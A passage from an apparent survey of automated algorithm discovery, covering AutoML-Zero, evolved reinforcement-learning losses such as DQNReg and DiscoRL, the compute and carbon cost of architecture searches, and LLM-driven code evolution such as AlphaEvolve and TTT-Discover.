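Working programs are too rare in this space for random search. To measure how rare, Real and colleagues had to make the problem much easier by using regression tasks with eight input numbers, allowing only the operations that a known solution needs, and fixing the length of each function to match that solution. A program succeeded if its error was lower than that of a hand-designed program. Evolution and random search evaluated the same number of programs on four types of task.

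| How rare successful programs are | Evolution's success rate, as a multiple of random search's |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10^6 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 10^7 | 5.6 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 150 |
| 1 in 10^12 | 23,000 |

The multiples probably understate evolution's lead, because the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run. On the hardest task, random search would have to sample about 3 trillion programs for a 95% chance of success. At 10,000 programs per second, that would take one core more than nine years, compared with about four hours at evolution's success rate.

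On nonlinear tasks, random search found no solutions. The labels for these tasks came from small two-layer "teacher" networks with random weights. When candidates had to solve only one task, evolution copied the teacher's weights into the code as constants. With 100 tasks at once, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learns its weights by a form of backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients layer by layer. The gradient for the second layer is only approximate, because it accounts for whether a unit was active but not how strongly.

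### From an empty program to a working classifier

The main experiments used the CIFAR-10 tasks and nearly the full list of operations. The earliest useful programs were linear models with fixed weights written into the code. A flawed version of gradient descent appeared next, and later mutations repaired it. Other improvements included clipping large errors, ReLU, random starting weights and normalised gradients.

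The best program does not use ReLU. Removing lines that made no difference leaves this calculation, where x is the image, u is random noise and W is a matrix of weights:

a = x + u and b = x − u

o = aᵀ·W·b

g = (label − prediction)·a·bᵀ

W ← W + η·g / |g|

The prediction is o squashed to a probability between 0 and 1. A linear model can only add up the evidence from separate input numbers, while this "bilinear" one can weigh pairs of them. Dividing g by its length |g| keeps every step the same size. The program also adds up all the versions of W from training and uses the total to classify new images. This gives the same classifications as averaging them, because dividing by the number of versions does not change the predicted class.

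To find out which techniques mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and retuned the program. Accuracy fell by 4.11 points without the summed weights, 1.46 without the bilinear form, 1.20 without the normalised gradient and 0.16 without the noise.

They then compared the evolved program with two hand-designed methods on full-size images. They gave each hand-designed method as much compute for tuning as the evolved program had used for discovery and tuning combined. The table shows accuracy on two-class tasks.

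| Source of images | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, shrunk | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The gain of 1.84 points on CIFAR-10 is about ten times the variation between seeds, and the gains on other datasets make it unlikely that the program had merely adapted to CIFAR-10. Equal compute also makes this a fairer comparison than most in the field. But the human designs were very simple. The researchers added the four techniques to simpler algorithms and they helped there too, so a two-layer network with averaged weights would probably have closed part of the gap. Modern image networks are far more accurate than either the evolved program or the human designs, and they depend on convolutions,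 which the search space could not represent.

Even at large scale, only 13 of the 20 main experiments produced a program that beat the two-layer network on pairs of classes held out from the search. In a simplified version of the experiment, no search with 10 processor cores found a program that beat a plain network, while 10% of searches with 100 cores and 53% of those with 1,000 cores did.

Evolved programs could also fail on new data in a way that resembled meta-overfitting. Some computed their learning rate from an unrelated quantity, such as the length of a vector, that happened to work well on the small tasks. On larger inputs the quantity changed and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with tunable constants.

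### Techniques that appeared when the task needed them

In another set of experiments, evolution started from the two-layer network it had found on the teacher tasks. The researchers altered the CIFAR-10 tasks in three ways and ran 30 searches for each alteration, along with 30 control searches.

| Altered task | Control | Technique that appeared | Searches with the technique: altered task | Searches with the technique: control |
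|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples | 800 examples | Noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | Learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 10 classes | 2 classes | Learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The noise resembles dropout, which people also use to stop a network from memorising a small dataset. One program shrank the learning rate by replacing it with its arctangent after every example, an unusual schedule with the same effect as a normal one. The arctangent of a small positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so a rate that starts at 0.37 falls to about 0.014 over 8,000 examples.

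The controls are the best evidence that evolution responded to the tasks rather than just drifting toward familiar tricks. Of the three techniques, the evidence is weakest for noise, which 22 of the 30 searches with little data did not find. The third technique is the closest the study came to an unfamiliar idea, because the researchers could not explain why it helps with ten classes.

### Discovery or rediscovery

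Real and Liang (2020) wrote in their blog post *AutoML-Zero* that "we have yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms." When Real and colleagues entered the work in a competition for evolutionary computation, they argued that it matched results that had counted as achievements when people first found them, including gradient descent, linear regression, bilinear models, weight averaging, added noise and gradient normalisation. The evolved program combined known ideas in a way that beat a simple network, but it introduced almost no new techniques.

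The choice of operations made some rediscoveries easier than they sound. One operation returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, which is the derivative of ReLU, so a program can compute that derivative in one line without having to derive it. Another multiplies two vectors to make a matrix, the form that the gradient of a layer's weights takes. In the teacher experiments, Predict had three lines and could use only the three operations a two-layer network needs, which made backpropagation much easier to find than it would be among all 65 operations.

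The design also biased the search against some methods. Because programs process one example at a time, evolution could hardly find batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many examples. The programs had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge both biases. Still, in the main experiments, evolution started from empty programs, used most of the operations and found gradient descent, which random search could not have done with any realistic amount of compute.

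### Evolved loss functions for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, as when a program learns a video game from its score. People have tried fewer variations on these learning rules than on image networks, which might leave more for a search to find. A common type of rule trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) of 2013 does this by minimising δ², where

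δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γ·max Q′(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next situation, Q′ an older copy of the network, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The rule, temporal-difference learning, moves each estimate toward the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next step.

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used regularized evolution to search for better loss functions. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations that computes a loss from one step of experience. The search ran for about three days on 300 processors and evaluated roughly 20,000 candidates. Only candidates that could train an agent to balance a pole on a cart were tested on harder tasks, mostly small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles.

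Starting from random programs, the search rediscovered DQN's loss. It did so only when candidates trained on two tasks, pole balancing and landing a spacecraft. With pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount γ, evidently because that task did not require one. Starting from DQN instead raised the final score on the training tasks by 40% and led to new variants. The simplest, DQNReg, has the loss

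δ² + 0.1·Q(s, a)

The extra term pushes estimates down. DQN tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which favors those that are too high. For a fixed target, the DQNReg loss is lowest when the estimate is 0.05 below that target. The shortfall grows because the next target depends on estimates that are also too low, and with γ = 0.99 it could reach 5 points of reward. Co-Reyes and colleagues confirmed experimentally that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values. A uniform shortfall does no harm because the agent only needs to know which action is best.

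DQNReg matched or beat DQN and its improved version, double DQN, on all the small training and test tasks. It was then tested on four Atari games, although none of its training tasks had used images.

| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
| Asteroids | 2,390 | 2,098 | 735 | 1,365 |
| Boxing | 100 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Bowling | 81 | 40 | 68 | 50 |

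PPO is another widely used human-designed rule. The scores for all three human rules come from their original papers, so part of the gap may reflect different training settings. Four games are also a small sample. Co-Reyes and colleagues point out that conservative Q-learning, a human-designed method published in 2020, also adds a penalty on Q to the loss, although for a different purpose.

Language models now write the variations in some of these searches. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports improvements in all 26 of its audited comparisons with the human-designed rules SAC, PPO and DQN, including a median gain of 39.8% over its own SAC baseline on 17 simulated control tasks. Some gains are tiny, such as a rise from 3,733 to 3,786 on one task, where both scores had standard deviations above 500. Others, such as a 363-fold gain on a pushing task where SAC scored 5, look enormous because the baseline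 had barely learned anything. Several gains between these extremes are well outside the noise, but they depend on how well the researchers had tuned SAC.

### DiscoRL

The other approach represents the rule as a neural network instead of a formula and trains that network, much as VeLO did for optimizers. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early version from DeepMind called Learned Policy Gradient. Although it was trained only on toy environments, it reached a non-trivial level on Atari games. But *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) found that its performance dropped on environments unlike those it had trained on, and that choosing the training environments more carefully reduced the gap.

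The largest attempt is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

1. Create a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. Give all the agents one shared "meta-network" with random weights. It takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent must minimise.
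3. Let the agents learn with this loss, and estimate how well they perform.
4. Calculate how a small change to each weight of the meta-network would affect that performance, and adjust the weights accordingly.
5. Repeat until the rule stops being random and becomes an efficient way to learn. Then freeze it and use it to train new agents.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of DiscoRL, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and tested it without further adjustment on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then trained Disco103 on all three collections and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were not used to train either. They report that DiscoRL beats or is competitive with the state of the art on several hard benchmarks, works for larger agents than those used in the discovery, and improves as the training environments become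 more numerous and varied. Some of the unassigned predictions tracked upcoming events, such as large rewards.

The Atari results are weaker evidence than the others because Disco57's weights were fitted to those 57 games, so its score there is partly a score on training data. People also developed DQN and its successors largely on Atari, which makes the comparison less lopsided than it looks, but the meta-network has far more room to adapt to particular games than a human-designed rule with a handful of constants. The unseen games are therefore the better test, and the claim there is that Disco57 is "competitive", which is weaker than "state of the art".

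### Tests of DiscoRL by other groups

Other groups have begun to run Disco103, whose weights and code are public. *GREMLIN* (2026), a study of rules trained on randomly generated environments, compared Disco103 with DQN on six human-designed tasks. Each method trained five agents per task for 4 million steps. Disco103 had a higher average score than DQN on Qbert and Seaquest, but not on Breakout, Space Invaders or the two simple control tasks. GREMLIN's own learned rule scored below DQN on all six.

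This comparison used small agents that read the game's memory, whereas the published Atari runs used a large image network and 200 million environment steps. A rule whose advantage depends on long runs and large networks could look ordinary here. But this setting is the relevant one for an engineer with a small problem, and a rule from 2013 does as well there.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared Disco with OPEN, another learned system, and with PPO trained by Adam. Its 240 runs covered two games, eight seeds and five reward scales, from 0.01 to 100 times the usual size. Disco often beat OPEN on Breakout but often did worse than both other systems on Freeway, and the ranking changed with the reward scale. The runs were short, at 464,000 steps, and they cannot isolate the effect of the learned rule because the three systems also differ in their networks and update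 schedules.

DiscoRL may also have limits that do not show up in these games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) notes that DiscoRL was trained only in single-agent environments. When several agents learn together, each one's progress changes the problem the others face, and the rule did not encounter this in training.

DiscoRL is the strongest candidate in reinforcement learning for a search that beat good human rules, but the evidence comes mainly from its inventors' tests. It is also hard to say how much of the result is due to its search method. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between methods of this kind. A convincing independent test would train full-size agents on unseen games, using Disco103 and a human rule whose settings had been tuned for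 those games. How much compute to allow for the tuning is debatable, since discovery took a large population of agents but happens only once, and anyone can then reuse the rule.

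## What the searches cost in compute and carbon

A search happens once and anyone can reuse its result, so its compute and emissions matter mainly in relation to the later training that benefits from it. Comparing the two requires a reliable figure for the search, but two published estimates of the carbon emitted by one search differ by a factor of 88.

### Accelerator-days

The table counts accelerator-days, a unit like the GPU-day that also covers other chips such as TPUs. The K40, P100, GTX 1080 Ti and H200 are NVIDIA GPUs.

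| Search | Chip | Chips and time | Accelerator-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's image networks (2016) | K40 | 800 for 28 days | 22,400 |
| NASNet (2017) | P100 | 500 for 4 days | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet (2018) | K40 | 450 for 7 days | 3,150 |
| ENAS (2018) | One GPU | Under 16 hours | About 0.5 |
| DARTS (2018) | GTX 1080 Ti | Four short searches | 1.5 or 4 |
| Evolved Transformer (2019) | TPU v2 | 200 for 6.8 days | 1,360 |
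| VeLO (2022) | TPU | 4,000 chip-months | About 120,000 |
| Lion (2023) | TPU v2 | 100 for 3 days, repeated | About 3,000 |
| Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun (2026) | H200 | 14,000 chip-hours | About 580 |

The last column doesn't rank the searches fairly because their chips differ too much. NASNet took 11 times fewer chip-days than the 2016 search, but Zoph and colleagues claim it was only about seven times more efficient, because its P100s are faster than the K40s used in the earlier search. Weight sharing accounts for the much larger drop in chip-days with ENAS and DARTS.

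Published figures also disagree. Zoph and colleagues report 28 days for the 2016 search, while the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks, which would halve the total. The longer time is more credible because Barret Zoph and Quoc Le worked on both searches. For DARTS, *IS-DARTS* (2023) lists 1.5 and 4 GPU-days for its two versions, and *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) lists 0.4 and 1.0. The *IS-DARTS* figures are about four times as high, probably because they count all four searches that the inventors ran, while the 2021 figures count only one.

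Most figures cover only part of the work. The 3,150 chip-days for AmoebaNet cover one experiment, but Real and colleagues ran five with evolution, five with reinforcement learning and five with random search, which took 47,250 K40-days in all. They apparently picked AmoebaNet-A from the five evolutionary runs, which took 15,750 K40-days. The figure for Lion covers only the searches that led to it. Chen and colleagues also ran 50 searches to study meta-overfitting, which would have taken 15,000 TPU-days in total if each was the usual size.

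For the search methods that use the least compute, testing the resulting network takes longer than finding it. Liu and colleagues trained their final CIFAR-10 network ten times, and each run took 1.5 days on one GPU. The training took 15 GPU-days in total, compared with 4 for the searches.

### How to compute emissions

A search's emissions are the product of five numbers:

emissions = chips × hours × power per chip × data-center overhead × grid carbon

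The power should include each chip's share of the memory, fans, network and host computer. The overhead is the electricity the building uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers, so a value of 1.58 means the building uses 58% more than the computers do, mainly for cooling. Grid carbon is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, with other greenhouse gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that has the same warming effect.

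Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, applied this formula to the search for the Evolved Transformer:

200 chips × 163 hours × 0.208 kW × 1.10 × 0.431 kg/kWh ≈ 3,200 kg

The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy and emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, roughly the emissions of three passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back. It took 979 million training steps at ten hours per 300,000 steps, or about 32,600 chip-hours, regardless of how many chips shared the work.

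Estimates of a search's carbon emissions depend on the accounting method. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the same search would have emitted only 0.6 tonnes in Google's Iowa data center. That figure credits Google with the clean power it buys on the local grid hour by hour. Iowa's grid was slightly dirtier than the one in Georgia that served the actual search, and without the credits the figure would be about 3.6 tonnes. The formula also leaves out the emissions from making chips and buildings.

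### The Evolved Transformer estimate and its correction

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that the same search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel. They assumed that each of the 979 million steps trained a large transformer on eight P100s, in a data center with average overhead on the average US grid.

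The next table breaks down the gap between the two estimates. Multiplying the ratios gives 88.

| Factor | 2019 estimate | 2021 correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size, as time per step on P100s | 1.01 seconds (large model) | 0.43 seconds (base model) | 2.33 |
| Batch size, as P100s needed | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Chip speed, as time per step of the smaller job | 0.43 seconds (P100) | 0.12 seconds (TPU v2) | 3.6 |
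| Power per chip | 189 watts | 208 watts | 0.91 |
| Data-center overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Grid carbon per kWh | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg | 1.00 |
| Total emissions | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 88 |

The factors in the first two rows multiply to 18.7, and this part of the gap came from a mistake. The search ran on the full translation dataset, but the candidates were base-sized models trained with an eighth of the usual batch size. Patterson and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the Evolved Transformer, concede that the original paper scattered these details over several subsections.

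The 2019 paper also contained a clue to the mistake. Its cost table has a second row for the search, on TPUs instead of GPUs, which Strubell and colleagues calculated from the base model's training time. The TPU estimate is 32,623 chip-hours and $44,055 to $146,848 in cloud costs, while the GPU estimate is about 2.2 million chip-hours and $0.9 to $3.2 million. No difference in chip speed could explain a 67-fold gap in hours. Strubell and colleagues left the TPU row's carbon figure blank because Google had not published the chip's power draw, so only the GPU estimate entered the debate.

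The other rows multiply to 4.7 and reflect a difference in what was estimated. Strubell and colleagues estimated what the search would emit on common hardware in an average data center, while Patterson and colleagues estimated what it actually emitted at Google. Correcting only the model and batch size gives 15.2 tonnes for the average data center. That is probably too low, because Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts for each P100 system, which would raise it to about 22 tonnes. The grid made no difference, although Patterson and colleagues quote the 2019 grid figure as 0.423 kg per kilowatt-hour, and the 0.954 pounds that Strubell and colleagues used is 0.433 kg.

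Google had an interest in a low estimate, and outsiders can't check its power measurements. But most of the correction comes from a factor of 18.7, which they can verify from published training settings.

Other writers then mistook the cost of the search for the cost of training a single model. Patterson (2022), in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, blames this mistake for claims that training the Evolved Transformer takes two million GPU-hours and emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. He puts the figures at 120 TPU-hours, $40 and 2.4 kg of emissions, about 120,000 times less carbon than claimed. The mistake was easy to make because the table in the 2019 paper listed the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

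### When a search pays for itself

Suppose a search uses an amount of compute S, and its result cuts the compute of later training by a fraction s. The search breaks even when

s × T = S, or T = S / s

where T is the compute that the later runs would have used without the result. With a saving of 1%, the search pays for itself once those runs exceed 100 times its own compute. Only runs that adopt the result count towards T, and s has to come from a comparison with a well-tuned baseline.

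On its own translation task, the Evolved Transformer cut the energy for one training run from 40 to 30 kWh at about equal accuracy. At that rate, it takes 750 runs to save the 7.5 MWh that the search used. Training a single large model can also save that much, as it did with Meena, a Google chatbot that used the design. Training Meena took 232 MWh and emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues say it would have emitted another 48.5 tonnes without the Evolved Transformer, a saving of 15 times the search's emissions.

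That estimate of the saving is probably too high. It implies that training an ordinary transformer would have emitted 50% more than training Meena did, while the translation test implies only a third more. Using the translation result, the saving would be about 32 tonnes, or ten times what the search emitted. Neither figure comes from a direct test at equal compute. But the search very likely broke even, because it needed to save only about 3% of Meena's training emissions to do so.

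It has probably saved little since then. The design did worse than the baseline in Narang and colleagues' comparison, so s is negative there, and later language models did not adopt it. Savings on one Google model offset the few resources the search used, but they are little evidence that the design was useful to anyone else.

The search that found Lion used about 3,000 TPU v2-days (S). If those chips had the same power draw and overhead as in the Evolved Transformer search, they used about 16.5 MWh, which would emit about 7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent on the Georgia grid. The table shows how much later training would be needed to save as much compute as the search used, under three assumptions about the saving.

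| Saving from Lion | Evidence | Later training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Its inventors' best image result | 21 MWh |
| 1% | An illustration | 1,650 MWh |
| 0% or less | Most independent tests on language models | No amount is enough |

The middle estimate of the search's energy use is about 1.3 times the 1,287 MWh that Patterson and colleagues estimate for training GPT-3, so even a tiny saving in training energy would soon offset it. Lion's adoption provides little evidence of such a saving, since MPT-7B, the clearest case outside Google, has no published AdamW run for comparison. Lion's lower memory use may be useful even if the optimizer saves no compute.

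VeLO has a much higher threshold. At a 1% saving, it would take 12 million TPU-days of later training to offset the compute used to develop it. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), a key justification for spreading that compute over later users is the claim that VeLO's speed-ups, which reached 16-fold on 14% of its inventors' test tasks, carry over to new tasks. The independent AlgoPerf tests contradicted this claim, so there was no saving to offset the compute.

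The break-even formula leaves out serving, the work of answering users' requests, which is a serious omission for architectures. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that serving takes 80% to 90% of machine-learning compute. If training takes 10% of a model's energy and serving takes 90%, a new architecture that doubles the training energy and cuts the serving energy by 20% still lowers the total by 8%. A search for smaller or faster networks can therefore save more energy than it uses, even if training takes no less energy than before. An optimizer normally has to make up for the energy used in its search by saving energy in training, unless it produces a better model.

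Hand design takes compute too, but researchers seldom report how much. Strubell and colleagues counted it for one language-processing system developed by hand over 172 days. The project's 4,789 training jobs took 9,998 GPU-days, mostly on NVIDIA Titan X cards. By their method, it emitted about 36 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, more than twice the 15.2 tonnes the method gives for the Evolved Transformer search once the model and batch sizes are corrected. One project can't establish how much hand design usually emits, but it shows that a search doesn't necessarily emit more.

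Weak baselines can also distort carbon estimates. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) repeats the 4.2-fold saving claimed for Primer and multiplies a fourfold gain from the model by gains from newer chips, better data centers and cleaner electricity to get a 747-fold cut in emissions over four years. Counting only Primer's twofold saving against T5++ would reduce the 747-fold cut to about 370-fold and credit the rest of the fourfold gain to human designs.

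### Searches run by language models

When a language model proposes the candidates, the account needs another term:

energy = energy to train the candidates + tokens × energy per token

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports the compute used by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which spent about two weeks trying to improve the speedrun's optimizer. Their roughly 10,000 training runs used 14,000 H200-hours, an average of 1.4 per run. The agents also processed 23.9 billion tokens, including tokens reused from a cache.

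Prime Intellect did not publish an energy figure. A rough estimate is that the training runs used 10.8 MWh and emitted 4.6 tonnes, somewhat more than the Evolved Transformer search at Google. This assumes 700 watts per chip, an overhead of 1.10 and the 2020 US average emissions of 0.429 kg per kWh. The company used idle chips, which made the experiment cheaper, but the chips still used electricity.

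The energy used to process the tokens is harder to estimate. It would double the total if each token averaged about 1.6 joules. Cached tokens need much less computation than new ones, and the published token count does not separate the two, so the language models' share of the energy could be small or large.

Prime Intellect's best result reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. If compute also fell by 2%, the new settings would have to be used for about 29,000 H200-days of later training to save as much compute as the agents' training runs used. Training one large language model could use that much compute, but the saving may not hold at that size, since the speedrun model has only 124 million weights. The contest also doesn't limit how long each step takes, so fewer steps may not mean less compute.

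## Language models that rewrite code to make training cheaper

Better code for the chips can make training cheaper without a new optimizer or architecture, because the same calculation runs faster. Language models now write some of that code. The usual method is code evolution, a search in which a language model proposes edits to a program and an automatic test scores them. Google credits this method with a 1% cut in the training time of Gemini, its main family of language models. It is much less certain how much of such gains comes from the evolutionary part of the method rather than from the language model alone.

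### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, an early system of this kind from Google DeepMind, looked for Python functions that solve mathematical problems. As Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the user supplies a scoring program and a skeleton with one function left to evolve. That function can start out trivial. The search then repeats this loop:

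1. Choose one of several separate populations ("islands") and draw two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. Put both into a prompt, the worse one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. Add the first line of version 2.
3. Have the language model write the rest of version 2.
4. Run the new program. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, store it with its score.
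5. From time to time, empty the worse half of the islands and restart each one from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

The best-known result is from FunSearch, which found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of them in a line. The search used about a million samples from a fast language model, and the choice of model didn't affect the results much.

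*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps FunSearch's loop but enlarges every part of it. FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines. FunSearch had to score each candidate in under 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours per candidate because it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its prompts include earlier programs, their scores and any background the user adds, such as research papers. The language model usually replies with passages of code to replace and their replacements. A fast Gemini model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger one occasionally makes better ones. AlphaEvolve runs small tests on candidates before large ones, much like the hurdles in the Evolved Transformer search.

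### Proposed edits and random mutations

Random mutations, like those in the search for Lion, don't depend on the program's purpose. A language model can make coordinated changes to several parts of a program and use techniques from its training data. *AdaEvolve* (2026), which presents a later system of this type, calls such edits semantic mutations, as opposed to random syntactic ones.

Novikov and colleagues describe how AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 mutations, the language models replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, added noise to the gradients, and changed the loss to favour whole and half numbers. Programs evolved this way found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm, took 49.

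The drawback of using a language model is that it tends to propose ideas from its training data, such as GELU and Swish in the search for activation functions, or the standard advice to replace Adam with AdamW. Random mutation is wasteful, but it isn't biased toward published ideas.

### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

The saving in Gemini's training came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs directly on the chip, which in this case multiplies matrices. A large matrix has to be cut into tiles, and the tile size determines how much time the chip spends moving data. Engineers had written a rule that picks the tile size for each matrix shape. AlphaEvolve evolved new rules and timed each one on real TPUs, using half of a collection of matrix shapes from actual use and keeping the other half as a test set. The best rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total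 training time by 1%.

These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the kernel used. If a kernel takes up a share f of training and becomes s times as fast, training time falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means that the kernel ran at 1.23 times its previous speed, the 1% fall in training time implies that the kernel originally took 5.3% of that time. If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the share was 4.3%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5%, and AlphaEvolve achieved about a fifth of that.

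The second kernel belongs to FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speed-up, and Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives "up to" 32.5%. The measurement was for one configuration of a model that serves users on GPUs, so the speed-up reduces the cost of serving, not training. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers rarely touch. Experts then confirmed that the new version was correct for every possible input.

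The largest saving probably came from scheduling. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if half of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula that scores each machine for an incoming job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each, the score is −3. If it would take half the processors but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The formula therefore favours machines whose free resources match the job's proportions, which leaves less capacity stranded. Google measured an average recovery of 0.7% of the computing resources in its whole fleet. That is more compute than 1% of Gemini's training, unless Gemini's training takes up over 70% of the fleet.

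AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, but Google's chip-design software independently found the same simplification later in the process.

The baselines for the kernels and the scheduler were expert designs already in use, much stronger than the baselines in most architecture searches. Google adopted the new tiling rule and the scheduling formula. But the measurements are Google's own, and Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution was necessary on only two mathematical problems. Nobody has shown how well a Gemini model would have done on the kernels or the scheduler by simply writing many versions from scratch.

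A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. The system also took two days instead of months to find better cache replacement policies, which decide what data to keep in fast memory. In Google's Spanner database, it cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

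Customers saw larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The update does not describe the code these companies started with. A twofold gain is much easier to find in code that few people have optimised than in Gemini's kernels, so these gains may be due more to the starting code than to AlphaEvolve.

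### Faster code and better learning algorithms

Google's tiling rule changes how quickly the chip does a calculation without changing the result, so the trained model should be the same apart from rounding. This avoids most of the problems that affected the searches for architectures and optimizers. The score is the running time on a real chip, rather than performance on a small proxy task that might be misleading. An incorrect kernel fails a direct check, while a bad optimizer's flaws may show up only after a long training run.

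A faster kernel can save no more than its share of the running time, and a tile size that suits one chip may not suit the next. A better learning algorithm could reduce the number of steps or the size of the model, which would reduce the compute for the whole run on any chip. But a search for one has to train models, which brings back all the difficulties with noise, weak baselines and transfer to larger sizes.

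ASI-Arch, a 2025 system from a group in China, is an example of this harder kind of search. Language models proposed, wrote and tested new architectures with linear attention, whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The group ran 1,773 experiments and reported 106 designs that beat the state of the art, but the comparison was with other linear-attention designs, chiefly DeltaNet. That is a narrower baseline than a well-tuned ordinary transformer, and a lead over DeltaNet can't show how much the search added to what the same language models would propose without it. The count of 106 also overstates the progress, because many of the designs are variations on the same few ideas and some of 1,773 noisy results will beat a baseline by luck.

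### TTT-Discover's GPU kernels

AlphaEvolve's language models stay fixed during a search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained the model on the problem it was trying to solve. Their system, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Choose eight earlier solutions, favouring good ones and ones that the search has seldom built on.
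2. Have the model write 64 new solutions from each, 512 in all.
3. Score them. For a kernel, the reward R rises as the running time falls.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights in the model to make the best solutions more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average attempt, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by

e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

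where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose three attempts have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and β is 2. Their weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. The method makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and the others less likely, so it discourages the middle attempt, which ordinary reinforcement learning would leave alone.

The main kernel test was TriMul, a matrix operation from the protein-folding system AlphaFold. It came from GPU MODE, a community that runs contests in writing GPU code. The table gives running times in microseconds. The middle column gives the best time from 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, as many as TTT-Discover made.

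| Chip | Best human kernel | Best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover | Speed relative to best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 | 2.06 times |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1.18 times |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 3,255 | 914 | 1.14 times |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 4,902 | 1,556 | 1.62 times |

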